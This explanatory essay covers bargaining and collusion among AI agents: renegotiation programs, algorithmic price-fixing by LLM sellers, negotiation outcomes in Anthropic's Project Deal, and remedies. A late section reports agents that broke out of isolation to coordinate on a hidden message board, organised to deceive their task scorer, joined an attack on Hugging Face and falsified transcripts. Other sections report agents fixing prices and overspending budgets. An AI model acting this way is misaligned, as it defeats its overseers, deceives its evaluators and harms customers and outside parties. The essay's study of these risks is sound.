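
In the Scheduling Game, both programs could replace every missed meeting with a meeting at Slot 3. The programs still default to different slots, but each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

Unlike a token game, this requires no joint contract. Each principal chooses its own program, so it needs a reason to add the second stage. If the programs don't agree on a replacement, adding the stage changes nothing, provided that the other program doesn't punish renegotiation by treating a renegotiation program worse than it would treat the default program inside it. If they do agree, the result is at least as good for both principals. A principal that believes nobody will punish renegotiation therefore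 never expects to lose by adding the stage. To conclude that the principal will add it, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the principal prefers a renegotiation program when the expected payoffs are equal.

### Accepting a range of replacements

The programs above succeed only if both rules name the same replacement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The players have to use the same selection rule, but they have no reason to fight over it, because a player who dislikes the rule can compensate by changing the set its program accepts.

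Accepting a larger set of outcomes makes agreement more likely but can leave a player worse off. Suppose player 1 accepts Slot 1 and any outcome that is worse for both players but still gives player 1 more than 1. If player 2 accepts only Slot 2 or Slot 3, they don't meet, and player 1 would have done better by also accepting Slot 3. But player 2 might instead accept Slot 3 or an even lottery between Slot 1 and a missed meeting, which has expected payoffs of (1.5, 0.5). Player 1 already accepts that lottery. If player 1 also accepted Slot 3, the selection rule might pick it instead, giving player 1 only 1. Player 1's program should therefore read player 2's program first and add Slot 3 only if player 1 would otherwise get less than 1.

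The same reasoning applies to every game in which the players can use lotteries. Each program first works out what would happen without the addition. A player's payoff in the Pareto meet minimum is the least it gets in any efficient outcome. If either player would get less than its minimum, the program adds outcomes that leave its own player no worse off and raise the other player to its minimum but no higher. In the Scheduling Game, both minimums are 1. After a missed meeting, player 1's program adds the outcomes from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and player 2's adds those from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The additions overlap at (1, 1), which is Slot 3.

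In the games from earlier sections, this gives the players a floor when their defaults both insist.

| Game | Both insist | With the floor | Failures that the lottery still includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | None |
| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | Different concerts 1 time in 5 |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | Different concerts 1 time in 3 |
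| Chicken | −9, −9 | 1, 1 | A crash 1 time in 6 |

The floor helps most in Chicken, where Rabin's guarantee for cheap talk adds nothing. The floor also protects drivers whose programs have both committed to daring. But no outcome in Chicken gives exactly (1, 1), so the drivers can reach those payoffs only through a lottery that sometimes ends in a crash, or by throwing away some of their payoff.

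### Why the guarantee stops there

The drivers' programs stop at the floor, (1, 1), even though both drivers would prefer (3, 3), because a more generous program would give the other side an incentive to hold out.

Suppose player 2's program in the Scheduling Game would have accepted Slot 1, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1. If player 1's program also accepts a lottery that gives player 2 a payoff of 1.5, player 2 has a reason to refuse Slot 1 and wait for the lottery. Player 1 then gets 2.5 instead of 3. Offering player 2 a payoff of 1 doesn't create this incentive, because player 2 gets at least that much from every efficient outcome.

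More rounds of renegotiation do not necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that must improve the outcome for both players in every round. If each player believes the other will probably concede almost everything in the last round, each player's best plan is to make only tiny concessions until then. Both then gain in every round but still finish barely above the floor. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this can happen with any fixed number of rounds, so no higher guarantee follows from their assumptions. Players with other beliefs may still do much better.

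### What real agents lack

The theory of program games assumes that each program can read the other exactly, can recognise whether the other is a renegotiation program, and always finishes its calculations. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave weaker assumptions to later work. An agent built on a large neural network fits the current assumptions poorly, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from these what it will do in a new negotiation. A developer could put a short, readable program in charge of the network, but the other side would have to verify that this program controls the agent.

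Simpler forms of conditional commitment already exist. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain, and national climate laws that take effect depending on other countries' laws. In both cases, the parties can read the conditions without having to understand how the other side thinks.

Token games make fewer demands for the same reason. In their 2025 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld focus on promises that others can check by observing what happened. A court can see whether the column driver conceded and the row driver paid. If the contract calls for a lottery, the drivers can use a public source of random numbers. By contrast, if two companies agree to give their representatives altered payoffs, each has to verify what the other's representative is trying to achieve. Enforcement also requires more than checking, because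 after both drivers have written "dare", someone must make them run the risk of a crash, or pay 24 to the bettor, when neither wants to.

Macé and colleagues also require agents to commit without treating their own choice as evidence about what the others will choose. If one agent commits first, its decision to include renegotiation may reveal private information, such as how much it fears a failure. The guarantee also assumes that every agent knows all the payoffs, and an agent that can misreport its own can change the floor.

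The hardest condition to ensure may be that a remedy does not make the agents' defaults more aggressive. Suppose that each principal in the Scheduling Game can insist on its favourite slot or give way to the other's, and that one principal expects the other to give way with probability s. Without renegotiation, insisting is worth 3s and giving way is worth 1 − s, so the principal gives way if s is below 1/4. If the programs replace every missed meeting with Slot 3, insisting is worth 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s and giving way is always worth 1, so insisting is at least as good as giving way whatever the other principal does.

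If both principals would otherwise have randomised, each expecting 0.75, they still gain because each now gets 1. But if one of them would have given way, they would have met at Slot 1 or Slot 2, and one principal would have got 3. Now both insist and meet at Slot 3, so that principal gets only 1. The replacement was safe for any given pair of default programs, but it changed which defaults the principals wanted to write.

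A token game avoids this by keeping the payoffs in proportion, so that giving way is as attractive as before compared with insisting. A rule that improves only the payoffs from failing to coordinate lacks this protection. Macé and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that nobody will bargain harder because an agent has added renegotiation, since the other side would gain nothing by punishing the addition. But a principal could insist more often because a missed meeting is now less bad, without meaning to punish anyone, and could make this change before knowing whom its agent will face.

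## Harm to principals and to people outside the agreement

An agreement can be efficient for the agents who make it and still harm people who had no part in it. These people, such as customers or bystanders, are usually not players in the base game, so a test of efficiency among the players doesn't count their losses. Agents can also harm their own principals by accepting deals that the principals would have refused.

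As a simple example of harm to outsiders, suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. At a price of P, customers buy 10 − P units, all from the cheaper seller or half from each if the prices are equal. If the sellers compete, each gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches 0. Customers then get 10 units for nothing. The first unit is worth about 10 to them and the last almost nothing, so the customers' total gain is 10 × 10/2 = 50. If the sellers instead agree to charge 5, they sell 5 units and share revenue of 25.

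| Price | Each seller's profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 48 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 25.5 |

When the sellers charge 5, they gain 25 and their customers lose 37.5. The difference of 12.5 is the value of the five units that customers no longer buy.

The bargaining solutions that disagree about asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky all allow this outcome. With a fallback of (0, 0), the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give each seller 12.5, and the utilitarian rule permits any division of the 25. The rules are working correctly, but the payoffs they are applied to include only the sellers' profits.

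If only the price can change, every price from 0 to 5 is efficient even when customers count as a third player, because any cut below 5 helps them and hurts the sellers. A price of 5 becomes inefficient only if customers can pay the sellers to lower it. They could pay the sellers 30 to charge nothing and still keep 20, which is more than the 12.5 they get at a price of 5, but thousands of separate customers can rarely organise such a deal.

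Safe Pareto improvements have the same limitation, because they are safe only for the players. If two sellers find a milder substitute for a price war, their customers lose the low prices that the war would have brought.

### What holds the sellers' agreement together

If the sellers meet only once and nothing enforces their agreement, it fails, because a seller who charges slightly less than 5 takes almost the whole 25. A shared correlation device barely helps. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) note in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that when prices in this kind of market move in fixed steps, no correlated equilibrium gives a firm more than the margin of a single step.

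Repeated play can make the agreement an equilibrium. Suppose each of two sellers charges 5 until one undercuts, and both then charge 0 forever. With a discount factor of d, keeping to the agreement is worth 12.5/(1 − d) to each seller, while undercutting brings almost 25 once and nothing afterwards. The agreement is therefore an equilibrium if d is at least 1/2. With n sellers, each gets 25/n per round, so d has to be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 4/5 for five.

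The same threat can sustain any price between 0 and 5, so the sellers still have to select an equilibrium. That is easy because both prefer 5, the monopoly price. A method that picks the best equilibrium for both players will lead two hunters to hunt the stag, but it will also lead two sellers to charge the monopoly price, as a cartel would.

This shows only that the high price can last. Bichler and colleagues point out that the theory of repeated games describes which outcomes players can sustain, but does not predict which one a particular process of adaptation will reach.

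### Pricing programs that never discuss prices

The best-known early evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which programs competed on price using Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn in each situation. The programs consistently learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

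Later work qualified this result. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe one explanation, that the programs experiment too little to discover that undercutting is profitable. Forcing them to experiment more pushes prices down. The result also depends on market structure. Bichler and colleagues studied sellers of identical products, where the cheaper seller takes every customer. They paired seven learning algorithms in all 28 possible ways, and after ten million periods 25 of the pairs had settled near the competitive price.

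Language models don't need this long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents built on GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw its own sales, profits and earlier notes, along with both sellers' recent prices. The researchers did not tell the agents how demand worked, that the competitor was a program, or that they should avoid price wars. In all 42 runs, the researchers asked the agents for high long-run profits. In half the runs they then repeated the importance of profit, and in the other half they mentioned that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor.

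Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The version that repeated the importance of profit led to much higher prices, and to total profits close to what a monopolist who owned both firms would earn. Some of these prices exceeded the monopoly level, which hurts both sellers and customers, as a price of 7 does in the table.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices. They reset runs to an early period and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, taken from another run. The agent then set substantially higher prices. On average, agents also responded to a competitor's price cut by cutting their own prices, and these cuts faded over several periods. The agents behaved much like the sellers in the example, although nobody had told them to punish undercutting.

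These runs date from the winter of 2023–24, but Fish and colleagues have since found that the results hold with GPT-5.2.

### Sellers that differ from each other

Most such experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents built on DeepSeek-R1 and introduced one difference between them at a time. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by instructing it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

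| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

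Most of these results fit the theory. An impatient seller has more reason to undercut, and a seller who cannot see the other's past prices cannot tell when to punish. The result for three sellers is an exception, since they took longer than two sellers to settle but ended up with higher prices. A difference in model size gave customers almost no protection, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

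Mixing different kinds of algorithm may not reliably protect against collusion either. Keppo and colleagues found that prices stayed close to competitive levels when language models competed with Q-learning programs, but Fish and colleagues report that their own finding of prices above competitive levels holds when firms use different pricing algorithms.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations, which found that margins in local duopolies rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits the idea that sellers must be similar for prices to be high. However, the 2026 paper also cites research in which all sellers' prices rose when only some of them adopted faster pricing technology.

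How a seller connects a model to the market can matter as much as which model it uses. In the market for identical products, Bichler and colleagues found that agents sustained high prices against their own copies if they set one price per period and saw the full record of past prices. Agents that received summaries, and chose a set of probabilities over prices every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price. In some mixed pairs, one agent kept its price high while the other learned to stay just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. Neither price settled, but both could stay above cost.

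Sellers have a reason to use such agents even if they don't want to raise prices together. In these experiments, language models earned more than many older algorithms because they adapted faster, though this advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that also learned from the competitor's prices.

### Agents that discuss prices or divide the market

If sellers' agents can send messages, they can agree on a price directly. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that when simulated sellers had an optional chat channel, models from every major developer repeatedly used it to agree on minimum prices, although nobody had told them to. One agent proposed that all of them ask for 63 in the next round and not undercut each other. The post is weaker evidence than a reviewed paper, and the instructions gave each agent only one goal, to maximise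 its cumulative profit.

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 in which language models ran firms that sold several goods, and the firms came to specialise in different goods without exchanging messages. If two firms take one good each, they may regard the division as fair, but the buyers of each good then face a monopolist. The same paper cites work by Affonso (2026) on a different case, in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents, which harms those agents' own principals.

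Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because collusion has a specific meaning in competition law. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers whatever reasoning produced them. They add that regulators who pursue tacit collusion between people also have to judge conduct, since nobody can verify what the executives were thinking.

### When one side has the better negotiator

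In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market in which agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees. Each person had $100 to spend and told an interviewing model what they wanted. The agents then found partners and made deals without consulting anyone. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose trades the employees carried out.

Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

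The employees barely noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

Telling an agent to bargain hard did not reliably help. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, which explained almost all of the difference. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. The participants were colleagues trading small items, so the results may not carry over to firms with more at stake.

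Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found larger gaps between older models. Nine models haggled over cars, electronics and property, each playing both buyer and seller against every model. As a seller, GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 selling, the choice of buyer changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, but with GPT-3.5 buying, the choice of seller changed it by up to 14.9 points. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit margin per sale, but it closed so few deals that its total profit suffered.

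Knowing what the other side wants does not necessarily help an agent either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents information about the other side's preferences. These agents described the preferences accurately but did not reliably get better deals. They often conceded what the other side valued without asking for what they valued themselves, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Agents can therefore have most of the information that a bargaining solution requires and still not reach the outcome it would select.

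A high rate of agreement can also hide losses. In one condition of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the seller made the first offer and agents reached a deal 99.4% of the time.

| Seller makes the first offer | Language models | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | 99.4% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.99 | 1.50 |
| Share of possible gains, ignoring delay | 96.1% | 100% |
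| Share of possible gains, counting delay | 65.8% | 92.9% |

If one agent simply gets a better price, its principal gains what the other principal loses, but delay can leave both worse off.

### Agents that break or misread their mandate

Zhu and colleagues told each buying agent its budget and each selling agent the wholesale cost, as limits it must not cross. Some buyers spent more than their budget or offered more than the retail price, and some sellers accepted less than cost. Other pairs kept negotiating without reaching a deal. The researchers set some budgets below the seller's cost, so that the only correct result was no deal.

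An agent can also serve its principal badly while staying within its limits. Buying agents with larger budgets gave in sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. A principal who tells an agent the most it may spend can therefore lose money, even if the agent never reveals the figure.

Some failures come from incomplete instructions. One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The opening interview had lasted less than ten minutes, and he could not correct the agent while it traded.

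Hadfield and Koh compare this to the difficulty of writing a contract that covers every case. In a large market, independent mistakes by many shopping agents mostly cancel out. But if the agents share a bias, for example towards one marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want, which affects buyers who never used an agent. An agent's small errors about its principal can also add up. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang (2025) in which agents search for a match among an unlimited number of candidates. When enough characteristics matter, a person does better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on the agents' search.

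Principals may also deliberately misstate their preferences. Hadfield and Koh recall Schelling's insight that people can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than they are, and they warn that AI agents could make this much easier. Suppose two agents use the Nash solution to divide 100, and both principals would really get 0 without a deal. If only one principal tells its agent to treat no deal as worth 60, that agent gets 60 plus half of the remaining 40, or 80. If both principals do this, the agents find no acceptable division and both principals get nothing. Colliding commitments have the same result, but here each agent has followed its instructions.

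### Agents that organised without permission

Agents can also find ways to coordinate that their developer did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tests in which it meant to keep thousands of agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

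Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. They shared an interest in deceiving the program that scored their work, and they organised large joint projects to find a way to do so. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, which often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received assignments that originated with this agent. The agents also developed shared signals for stopping work, vetoing a plan and marking who was responsible for it. Some took part in experiments that made them more likely to fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. About 700 eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

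The incident shows that a large group of agents can create its own communication channel and conventions, and that their cooperation can harm both their developer and outsiders. It did not test bargaining theory, because the agents wanted largely the same thing and mostly had to share information and divide work, not choose between outcomes they ranked differently. Nobody gave them a payoff table or measured what each would get without an agreement.

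METR's account mainly covers 7 to 13 July, and the investigators did not have every message. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

### The case for letting agents negotiate

Preventing agents from negotiating would also cause harm, including to outsiders who would benefit from an agreement. Two drivers in Chicken who cannot agree may crash and injure their passengers as well as themselves. When two companies' agents fail to agree on a technical standard, the companies' customers end up with products that don't work together.

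Agents may also make trades that people would not bother to arrange. Of the employees Anthropic asked, 46% said they would pay for an agent like theirs. Hadfield and Koh expect shopping agents to search more easily and know more about what is on sale, which could make sellers compete harder. Agents could therefore lower prices when working for buyers and raise them when working for sellers.

A ban on messages between agents would also fail to prevent much of the harm. The programs that Calvano and colleagues tested, and the agents in the Fish experiments, reached high prices without exchanging messages. Sellers can coordinate without talking because they agree about which equilibrium is best. Players who disagree about that, like the friends in Bach or Stravinsky, need to talk more, so a ban could hurt them most.

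Testing agents one at a time tells developers little about how groups of agents will behave, which is one reason for caution. Hadfield and Koh, citing a 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues, note that few evaluations measure how AI agents perform in multi-agent systems. In the pricing experiments, for example, Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it performed best as a single seller with no competitors. A high price counts as good performance in that role, so the test could not have shown what two such agents would do to their customers.

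### Records and limits

An inspector with a complete record of negotiations would find a message proposing that everyone ask for 63. The record is less useful when agents coordinate only through their prices. The agents in the Fish experiments wrote 88,419 sentences of plans, and only 239 mentioned a price war. An inspector searching for suspicious phrases would find few, although sentences like those 239 raised prices when the researchers inserted them.

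Agents may also tamper with the record. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The record therefore needs to come from a system the agents cannot alter, such as the payment service or the platform that carries their messages.

Limits on what agents may agree to also work better when software outside the model enforces them. Zhu and colleagues put the budget in the agents' instructions, and some agents ignored it. A payment system that refuses any purchase above the budget would have blocked those purchases. A similar check could stop a seller's agent from accepting a price below cost.

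A limit against high prices is harder to write. Keppo and colleagues found that agents built on GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. But harmless-looking changes in wording raised prices in experiments by Fish and colleagues, and Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to look beyond the instructions and the model. An auditor could run the whole system, with the data and memory it will have in use, against several kinds of competitor in a simulated market. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so companies may come under pressure to run such tests.

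Keppo and colleagues also discuss policies that restrict data sharing and encourage sellers to use different algorithms. Their experiments partly support both, since prices were lower when one agent had less data or used a different method. However, Bichler and colleagues observed high prices even when one of two language models could not see its competitor's prices, so hiding data does not guarantee competition.

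### Approval by principals

In Project Deal, agents could close deals without asking their principals, which Anthropic says it does not recommend for real use. Bichler and colleagues note that some companies already offer designs for shopping systems in which an agent prepares a price change and a person approves it.

Approval would probably have stopped the second snowboard purchase. It would have been less likely to stop the $38 bike sale, because people rated the weaker model's deals as fair. A principal would need something to compare the offer with, such as recent prices for similar goods or a second agent's estimate. Asking a person about every offer also slows the talks, and delay already used up much of the possible gain in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A principal could reduce the delay by approving a range in advance and reviewing only deals outside it.

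A principal's approval does not protect outsiders. If an agent tells a seller that charging 5 would raise its profits from 0 to 12.5, the seller has good reason to approve.

### Counting outsiders' interests

Agents could take outsiders into account by including the outsiders' payoffs in the welfare function, or by rejecting any agreement that leaves outsiders worse off than they would have been without it.

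This choice matters a lot in the two-seller market. Suppose the sellers apply the Nash solution to themselves and the customers, with every fallback set to 0. The product of the three gains is proportional to P²(10 − P)⁴, which is largest when P is 10/3. Each seller then gets about 11.1, and the customers get about 22.2, which is more than 12.5 but much less than the 50 they would get from competition. If the agents instead have to leave customers with at least 50, they cannot agree on any price above 0.

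The results differ because each assumes a different fallback for the customers. A fallback of 0 assumes that customers would get nothing unless the sellers agreed, when they would do best if the talks failed. So it is again necessary to estimate what would happen without an agreement, this time for people who take no part in the talks. Sellers have a reason to claim that prices would have been high anyway, and a regulator would have to test that claim against evidence from similar markets.

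A strict rule against harming any outsider would also block useful agreements. If two manufacturers settle on one plug, their customers gain, but a company that makes adapters loses its business. A rule that adds up everyone's gains and losses would allow the agreement if the customers gained more than that company lost. In the two-seller market, it would also choose a price of 0, which gives the highest total. But it requires comparing gains and losses across people, the same difficulty the utilitarian rule has with two players.

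Sellers have little reason to adopt either rule voluntarily, since keeping the price at 0 costs each of them 12.5 per round. A law would have to require one of the rules, or a platform could make it a condition of trading there. Whoever enforced the rule would have to watch prices as well as messages, because sellers can keep prices high without communicating.
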